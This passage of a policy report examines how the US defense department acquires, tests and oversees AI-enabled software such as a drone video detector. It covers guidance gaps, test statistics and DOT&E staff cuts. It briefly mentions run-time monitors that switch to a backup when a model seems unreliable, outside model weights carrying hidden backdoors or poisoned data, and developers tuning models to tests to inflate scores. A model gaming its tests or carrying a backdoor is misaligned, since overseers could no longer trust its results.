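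Run-time assurance does the last of these automatically. An independent monitor checks the model's inputs and outputs and switches to a backup system when those checks suggest the model is unreliable. For the analysts, the backup could simply be watching the video without markings. If a model steers the drone, the backup has to be another control program that can fly it safely, and engineers must prevent the two from endlessly handing control back and forth. The monitor also has to detect when the model is wrong, and detecting that it is wrong about a truck under snow may be almost as hard as finding the truck.

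### How much of this the Pentagon's guidance covers

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether a program office would learn any of this from official guidance. Lugo and Davis collected 20 documents as of November 2025, including the pathway's instruction, policies on testing and cybersecurity, and separate guidance on AI. They then worked through the pathway's planning phase with two hypothetical programs.

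The AI program combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. It runs on equipment near the fighting, where connections are unreliable. The comparison program is a flight planner that calculates fuel-efficient routes from aircraft data, airspace restrictions and weather. Since both programs use the same pathway, a gap that appears only in the targeting program probably comes from the AI rather than from general vagueness in the rules.

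From earlier research, Lugo and Davis drew eight properties that make AI different to buy:

- Training data are part of the product.
- Models change and drift.
- Outputs vary with conditions, so nobody can test every case.
- People often can't tell why a model gave an answer.
- Ethical and legal limits can decide whether the military may use the system at all.
- Outside models and data sets can bring in hidden security and licensing problems.
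- The tools change quickly.
- Performance often depends on specialized chips.

They used the eight properties to help choose five planning problems, then graded the guidance on those problems rather than on each property. "Explicit" means the guidance gives a direct instruction, such as a required content item, a responsible person or a trigger for a decision. "Partial" means the guidance includes something relevant, but it is too vague to apply consistently. "Absent" means the guidance gives the program office no meaningful help.

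| Planning problem | Grade for the targeting program | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No required content on the origin of training data, the quality of labels or versions of data sets |
| Testing | Explicit | Advice specific to AI is in separate guidance |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking data, weights, code and the deployed version |
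| Upkeep after fielding | Partial | No standard for detecting drift and no trigger for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No planning document or review that checks whether people can override the system |

For the flight planner, Lugo and Davis judged the guidance generally sufficient on all five. That may be generous, since the Software Engineering Institute's advisers found staff on ordinary programs misreading the pathway's basic documents. The "explicit" grade for testing is also generous, because it depends on guidance from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Lugo and Davis acknowledge that an office unaware of this guidance could test a model much like ordinary code.

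The lack of a trigger for renewed approval looks like the most serious gap. Without one, they warn, a team may treat a substantially different model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs. Continuous authorization makes this mistake easier to make, because the new model may already have all the required security evidence.

Lugo and Davis propose a third variant of the pathway, for AI, alongside those for applications and embedded software. Programs using it would add an annex on training data and define their triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and renewed authorization. They would also have to plan for human oversight and record which data produced which weights. Without these requirements, the government has to already know what to ask for or accept whatever the contractor suggests. Lugo and Davis also note that the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in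 fiscal 2025 and $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in fiscal 2026. The later figure covers more kinds of system, so the real growth is probably smaller.

The required content seems more valuable than the new variant. A detector on a drone is both AI and embedded software, and its managers would have to decide which variant applied or how to combine the two. The department could add the same annex and triggers to both existing variants.

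This was an exercise on paper, and one person did all the grading. Lugo and Davis explain that only one of them had direct experience of defense acquisition, so they couldn't report whether two graders would have agreed. They studied planning, not what happens once releases begin. Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyze intelligence with machine learning, inspired part of the targeting program, but the results don't measure Maven or any other real program. In practice, teams may set sensible drift limits without a policy telling them to, or ignore good guidance. Lugo and Davis leave the comparison with real programs and contracts to later research.

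### What the September 2026 rules added

The department issued its new software policy, *Accelerated Mission Software*, after Lugo and Davis had collected their documents. Paragraph 3.6 covers AI but combines rules for AI that helps people write code with rules for AI in the finished product.

*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) mainly covers AI-written code. Developers remain accountable for any code that an AI tool writes. A person must approve AI-written changes to functions that are critical for security or safety, and all AI-written code goes through much the same review and testing as other code. Developers may not enter non-public code into a generative AI tool unless the tool runs on the department's systems and the department has approved it. These rules would apply if a developer used a coding assistant to move the labels on the drone video,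 even though the label code contains no AI.

A shorter passage covers the detector. For each "AI-enabled capability", the Department of War requires the responsible organization to:

- work out the risks of that particular use and how to reduce them,
- set measurable performance benchmarks,
- verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and
- keep monitoring the benchmarks while the AI is in operation.

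This improves the guidance on testing and upkeep. An office that never finds the separate AI guidance will now learn from the main software policy that it needs benchmarks. But the policy sets no threshold for drift and no trigger for retraining or rollback, so the drone program could watch its detector's score fall all winter and still comply with the wording of this passage.

Traceability improved less. Programs must record the models, versions and significant data sets "used to generate or test software", and keep this record with their other software evidence. The wording clearly covers a coding assistant, but it may not cover the images that trained the detector, because those images produced a model and didn't generate or test code in the ordinary sense. The department says the record should help people trace "AI-driven components", which suggests a wider purpose. A cautious program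 would record its training images anyway.

The gaps in data quality and human oversight remain largely open. The Department of War requires "sufficient" data rights but sets no standard for labels. By default, programs should make source code, algorithms and descriptions of data formats reusable across the department, but training data and model weights aren't on the list. The requirement for human approval applies to developers checking code and doesn't help an operator who needs to reject a bad targeting recommendation.

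### Models that the government buys

So far the drone program has trained its own detector, but it could buy one instead. The department now generally prefers that its organizations look for existing, open-source or commercial products before they develop anything new. The pathway's rules for custom software direct programs to negotiate for source code and data sets, but a company that has spent heavily on a general-purpose model has little reason to give one customer its weights or training data.

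The supplier may also change the model. If the supplier hosts it and the program sends it video over a network, the supplier could replace it overnight. The software around the model would stay the same and nobody on the program would commit a change, so the pipeline wouldn't start and wouldn't run the program's tests on the new model.

A contract can prevent some of this. Lugo and Davis point to an April 2025 White House budget office memo on buying AI, which supports contract terms for continued testing and monitoring. It recommends that agencies control their own test data, drawn from conditions like those in which they will use the system. It also provides for rollback and for performance standards that a new version must meet before deployment. The drone program could keep a private collection of labeled video and test every proposed version on it.

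The program could also insist on keeping a copy of the weights on its own computers. The onboard version would need a local copy anyway for when the drone lost its connection. The model would then change only when the program installed a new one. The program still wouldn't know what data the supplier had used to train the model, and Lugo and Davis note that outside weights can carry hidden backdoors or the effects of poisoned data. An entry in the component list would identify the model but wouldn't reveal its training data or these flaws.

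The Department of Defense warns that when a separate company develops the model, the software team may lack the information it needs to include the model in automated tests. Its engineers suggest deciding who will update the model, how often, and what will happen if its performance becomes unacceptable.

In *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved*, Green (2026) proposes that the department buy access to AI models and coding agents and use them to build nearly all of its applications itself. Green took part in an Army pilot of such tools and built a searchable collection of acquisition laws and regulations over two weekends. It took less than 20 hours of his attention and about $1,700 in AI fees. He estimates that a contractor would have charged between $840,000 and $1.2 million. This was one prototype, and his estimate comes from a standard cost formula rather than a contractor's bid, but the approach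 would still be much cheaper even if the estimate were badly wrong.

Green's approach would give the government full ownership of the code it builds, including the drone software's labels, maps and menus. But if a company supplied the detector and kept the weights, the program couldn't retrain it. When the snow came, the team would have to wait for the supplier to improve the model, find another supplier, or go back to watching the video unaided.

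## Whether testing can keep up with continuous release

If a supplier sends the drone program a better detector, someone has to test whether it works before analysts rely on it, and repeat this for every later version. The AI commission left this problem to the department in 2021. The department's approach so far is to spread testing throughout development, automate as much of it as possible and reuse the results.

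### Who tests what

Each military service has its own test organizations, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which plan and run the tests. DOT&E writes the policy for operational testing, approves plans for the programs it oversees, and reports the results to Congress and the secretary of defense. The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), a manual for all acquisition routes, divides up the work roughly like this:

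| Stage | Typical tests | Who runs them |
|---|---|---|
| Building the code | Unit tests, regression tests, component checks | Developers |
| Testing the whole system | Functional, integration and usability tests | Contractor's testers if the contractor owns the software factory; an integrated test team if the government does |
| Last checks before release | Load tests, user acceptance, early operational assessment | The same testers, with operational testers running the assessment |
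| Deployment to users | Operational test in realistic conditions | Service's operational test agency |
| Use | Monitoring, yearly value assessment | Operators, users and the program manager |

Developmental and operational testers are supposed to share test events but judge the results separately. For example, when the Army tests an AI vehicle detector on live video, developmental testers might count the trucks it misses while operational testers check whether it helps analysts find a convoy sooner. Sharing the event avoids a second range test, and the operational testers can still disagree with the developers.

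Data from the pipeline can replace only some operational testing. A service's test agency must run an independent test whenever those data can't show how the software performs with trained users in realistic conditions, including enemy interference. The test strategy must also cover realistic missions for each software release. This is manageable with yearly releases but takes a great deal of work with monthly ones, and under the manual, test agencies need to put their own people into development teams only "as resources allow." The program manager, who is under pressure to deliver, decides when to deploy the software.

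### When DOT&E has to approve

Congress requires DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, to approve all operational test plans for major defense acquisition programs, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review of Pentagon test policies. The office's main duties date from a 1983 law. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) notes that troops had earlier received weapons, such as the M16 rifle, that were not adequately tested and failed in combat. The law now requires an operational test before mass production.

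Pathway programs are exempt from major-program status, so the approval requirement doesn't automatically apply to them. The production checkpoint also fits software badly, because software has no production run to delay. The pathway itself requires operational testing before an application's first release, but that requirement comes from a Pentagon instruction.

Putting a program on DOT&E's oversight list restores much of what the exemption removes. The Department of Defense gives DOT&E the final say on a listed program's test strategy and lets it approve the planned test funding and operational test plans. DOT&E also judges whether the testing was adequate and whether the software is effective, suitable and survivable. The Defense Acquisition University says a listed program may also need a full test master plan.

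According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a program can get onto the list because its cost reaches or may reach the major-program threshold, because Congress or the department takes a strong interest in it, or because it provides a critical combat capability. A billion-dollar pathway program would therefore qualify despite its exemption, but a small tool for drone analysts probably wouldn't.

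The list is weaker protection than a law that names the programs. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a later study of DOT&E's reorganization, GAO asked whether explicit requirements were needed to guarantee some oversight of programs outside the major category. The list's coverage of the middle tier, another fast acquisition route, is a reason to worry. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the list in February 2026, although DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of them.

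### What testers must accept as evidence

The September 2026 software policy involves operational testers more closely in development. In paragraph 2.7, the Department of War tells DOT&E to require testers to plan early, observe development and accept data they didn't collect themselves "as test evidence of sufficient operational fidelity." These data are validated results from automated tests, security scans, performance data and telemetry (the data a system sends back while people use it).

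The sensible reading of that phrase is that testers accept data once somebody has shown that the conditions were close enough to real operations. But a program in a hurry might argue that validated data count as realistic by definition. The paragraph doesn't specify who validates the data or how close the conditions must be, so testers may have to argue about both for each program.

Paragraph 3.5.d has a firmer safeguard for cybersecurity. Automation supplies only part of the evidence, and programs must still hold periodic, independent government cyber tests to check earlier findings and explore how an attacker might get in, though the policy does not say how often. It does not require periodic independent tests of a model's accuracy. The ordinary rules for operational testing still apply to the detector, but the recurring check written specifically for AI is the program's own monitoring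 of its benchmarks.

### How many trials a new model needs

Suppose a model steers the drone, and a failure means flying into airspace that the operator has closed. The program wants to show that fewer than 1 percent of flights fail. If the true rate were exactly 1 percent, each flight would have a 0.99 chance of going well, and *n* independent flights would all go well with probability 0.99^n. The program can claim 95 percent confidence once this probability is 0.05 or less:

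0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

It therefore needs 299 flights without a single failure. The same calculation for other limits gives:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials per version | Trials a year with monthly versions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | 708 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 3,588 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 35,940 |

The last column assumes that trials of one version count for nothing with the next.

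A model that meets the requirement can also fail such a test. If it fails on 0.5 percent of flights, half the limit, it has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. The program could allow one failure, but it would then need 473 flights for the same confidence.

With stored images, this testing is not much of a burden, because a computer can run a detector on 2,995 labeled images quickly and the pipeline can repeat the test for every version. The images must be independent, since 299 frames of the same truck on the same road are closer to one trial than to 299. The program also has to keep the images from the developers, who might otherwise tune each version to the test and raise its score without improving the detector.

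Field trials are slower. If a range can run four realistic flights a day, 299 flights take 75 working days. The program would still be testing January's model in April, with three newer versions waiting. A full year's 3,588 flights would take 897 working days. A range also needs crews, safe airspace and a stand-in for the enemy. DOT&E lists safety, security, cost and logistics among the limits on live testing.

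### Letting evidence carry over

Hardware programs have this problem too. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in February 2025 that the Air Force couldn't use data from hundreds of flight hours on prototype T-7A training jets to judge whether the aircraft was effective or suitable, because Boeing had changed the design so much. A retrained AI model can change as much between monthly releases.

The simplest remedy is to retrain the model less often than the program releases software. If a release changes only the map display, earlier trials of the steering model still count, provided the new code gives the model the same inputs. A program that releases every month but retrains twice a year would need 598 flights a year at the 1 percent level instead of 3,588. This gives up some of the speed that made the software approach attractive, but only for updates to the model.

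Simulation could save more. The program would run every version through thousands of simulated flights and fly enough real ones to check the simulator's predictions. If those predictions prove accurate across several versions, a good simulated result for the next version is fairly strong evidence that it will also do well in real flights. But the checking costs money. DOT&E turned down only one test plan and one master plan in fiscal 2025, both because there were too few resources to validate the simulations.

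Run-time assurance could help as well, because the monitor rarely has to change. Test results for a monitor that turns the drone away from closed airspace can stay valid while the model changes every month. The program would still have to check that each new model works with the monitor, and the monitor's test results would not show whether the drone finds its targets.

Statisticians can count part of the evidence from earlier trials toward a new version. Suppose the program counts evidence from the previous version at half its value. After 299 flights for the first version, each later version needs about 150 new flights, for a total of 1,949 in the first year. This cuts the work almost in half, but the program can't determine from this calculation whether half is the right discount. It might count more of the old evidence after a small retraining and none after switching to a new model from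 a different supplier.

### The case for testing early and all the time

Supporters of continuous testing can point out that one large test at the end is poor at finding rare faults. If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, a 299-trial test has only about a 3 percent chance of triggering it. If people then use the tool 100,000 times, the fault would appear about ten times, and good monitoring could catch it. Repeated tests during development also find common faults before other work depends on them. The Department of Defense's *Software DT&E in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) supports this approach, treating government testing as one continuum that has to adapt to rapid development.

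GAO's December 2025 review is the best official support for this side. The auditors compared the test policies of the Pentagon and the services with three practices of leading commercial companies: involving testers from the start, testing in repeated cycles with digital models of the product, and collecting user feedback throughout. They also visited three test organizations and examined documents from eight weapon programs.

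The rules for software and urgent purchases were the strongest on testing. Test strategies on the software pathway must describe repeated testing, testers help shape the acquisition strategy, and a user agreement secures users' time. The rules for major programs and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely lacked these practices. Officials from nearly half the programs said they hadn't asked testers for input on their acquisition strategies. Leaving testers out can cause delays later. Air Force testers described cases in which they needed an extra year of negotiation to get data and models from a contractor.

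GAO made 13 recommendations. Twelve apply the three practices to the policies of the Pentagon, the Air Force, the Army and the Navy, and the other would require programs to get testers' input on acquisition strategies. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, for which the Navy argued that its policy already brought users into test planning. GAO replied that involving users in planning does not replace an agreement that secures their feedback throughout testing.

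GAO's review shows that the pathway's rules resemble good commercial practice, but GAO didn't examine whether commercial methods work for trained models. It also didn't count the faults that early and late testing find, so the review can't settle which finds more. The review does weaken the complaint that testers cause delay. GAO compares testing to a "canary in the coal mine" because tests reveal trouble that starts with unrealistic program plans.

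Operational testers of the F-35 fighter had to wait for usable software. DOT&E reported that during most of fiscal 2025, the software for the jet's older computers was too unstable and incomplete for most operational testing, and a version for the newer computers was also unsuitable. Dedicated testing of the older-computer version began only that September, and the F-35 fielded no new combat capability that year.

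### What realistic tests still find

Critics of relying on automated tests argue that a pipeline checks only what somebody thought to include. It can replay recorded video, but it can't easily reproduce a tired analyst, a jammed radio link or an enemy who has learned what the detector misses. Monitoring is also limited because it produces data only once people are using the software, and a weapon's first recorded failure may kill someone.

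DOT&E's latest figures give them some support. In fiscal 2025 the office was able to judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four (36 percent) fully effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. It found three of 13 systems suitable, meaning roughly that units could operate and maintain them. Immature software was among the common problems. Eleven systems are too few to establish a trend, and many involve a lot of hardware. Still, realistic tests kept finding serious faults in systems that had already been through other testing.

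Testing was often incomplete. DOT&E called the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. In ten of its 28 system reports, DOT&E couldn't reach a full verdict because early fielding or early testing had produced too little data. Any program that plans to field first and learn from use could face the same problem.

The military's electronic health record, MHS GENESIS, shows both the value of realistic testing and how late its results can arrive. Testers tried its billing component with real staff in fiscal 2023. Front-desk workers could register patients but failed to capture some of the health-plan details that billing needed, partly because their training was poor. A test of the code alone could easily have missed this. But DOT&E published its report in February 2025, too late to inform the rollout, since the department had finished installing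 the system at all its major medical facilities almost a year earlier. By then the program had already dealt with several of the findings.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* page describes methods for testing AI as "still emerging" and says many AI components are difficult to test comprehensively. DOT&E wants credible synthetic ranges where autonomous systems can run with their real hardware and software in the loop. It also says testers need more expertise in data analysis and software integration to measure the performance and risks of AI-enabled systems. Without such ranges and expertise, testers can run thousands of tests on stored images and still know little about how a model behaves in combat.

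### Fewer people to check the evidence

Developers and testers can reasonably share data as long as someone independent has time to examine it. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate any work that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. The figures in GAO's 2026 study add up to 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, but staffing was only one of several reasons.

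*After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) presents the order as a way to reduce bureaucratic friction and concentrate on the office's core legal duties. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. An office that reviews fewer plans might also review them faster, which would help programs that release often.

But the remaining staff told GAO that they had to take on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. In August 2025, DOT&E had too few staff to observe a cyber assessment of the department's cloud office software, so it planned to read the testers' report instead.

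This complicates continuous testing, which probably needs more independent expertise than a single test at the end. A pipeline produces results all year, and evaluators have to judge whether the automated tests resemble real missions and how much old evidence applies to a new model. A small office could do this well with good shared data and validated simulators, but DOT&E still lists both among its needs.

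According to GAO, Hegseth's November 2025 acquisition memo orders the department to modernize test infrastructure and adapt its test methods, but also to reduce test oversight and streamline requirements. GAO had sent its draft review to the Pentagon months earlier and didn't assess whether the memo would fix the problems GAO had found. Less oversight may do little harm if better ranges and simulators come first, but DOT&E lost most of its civilian positions within about a month, and new test infrastructure takes far longer to build.

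Outsiders may also find test results harder to follow. In August 2026 the department removed links to DOT&E's annual reports and oversight lists from the office's website, calling it a "proactive measure" for operational security. POGO found that the files were still on the site on August 17 and posted its own links to them. A letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026) objected to the removal and argued that the staff cuts endangered troops and taxpayers' money.
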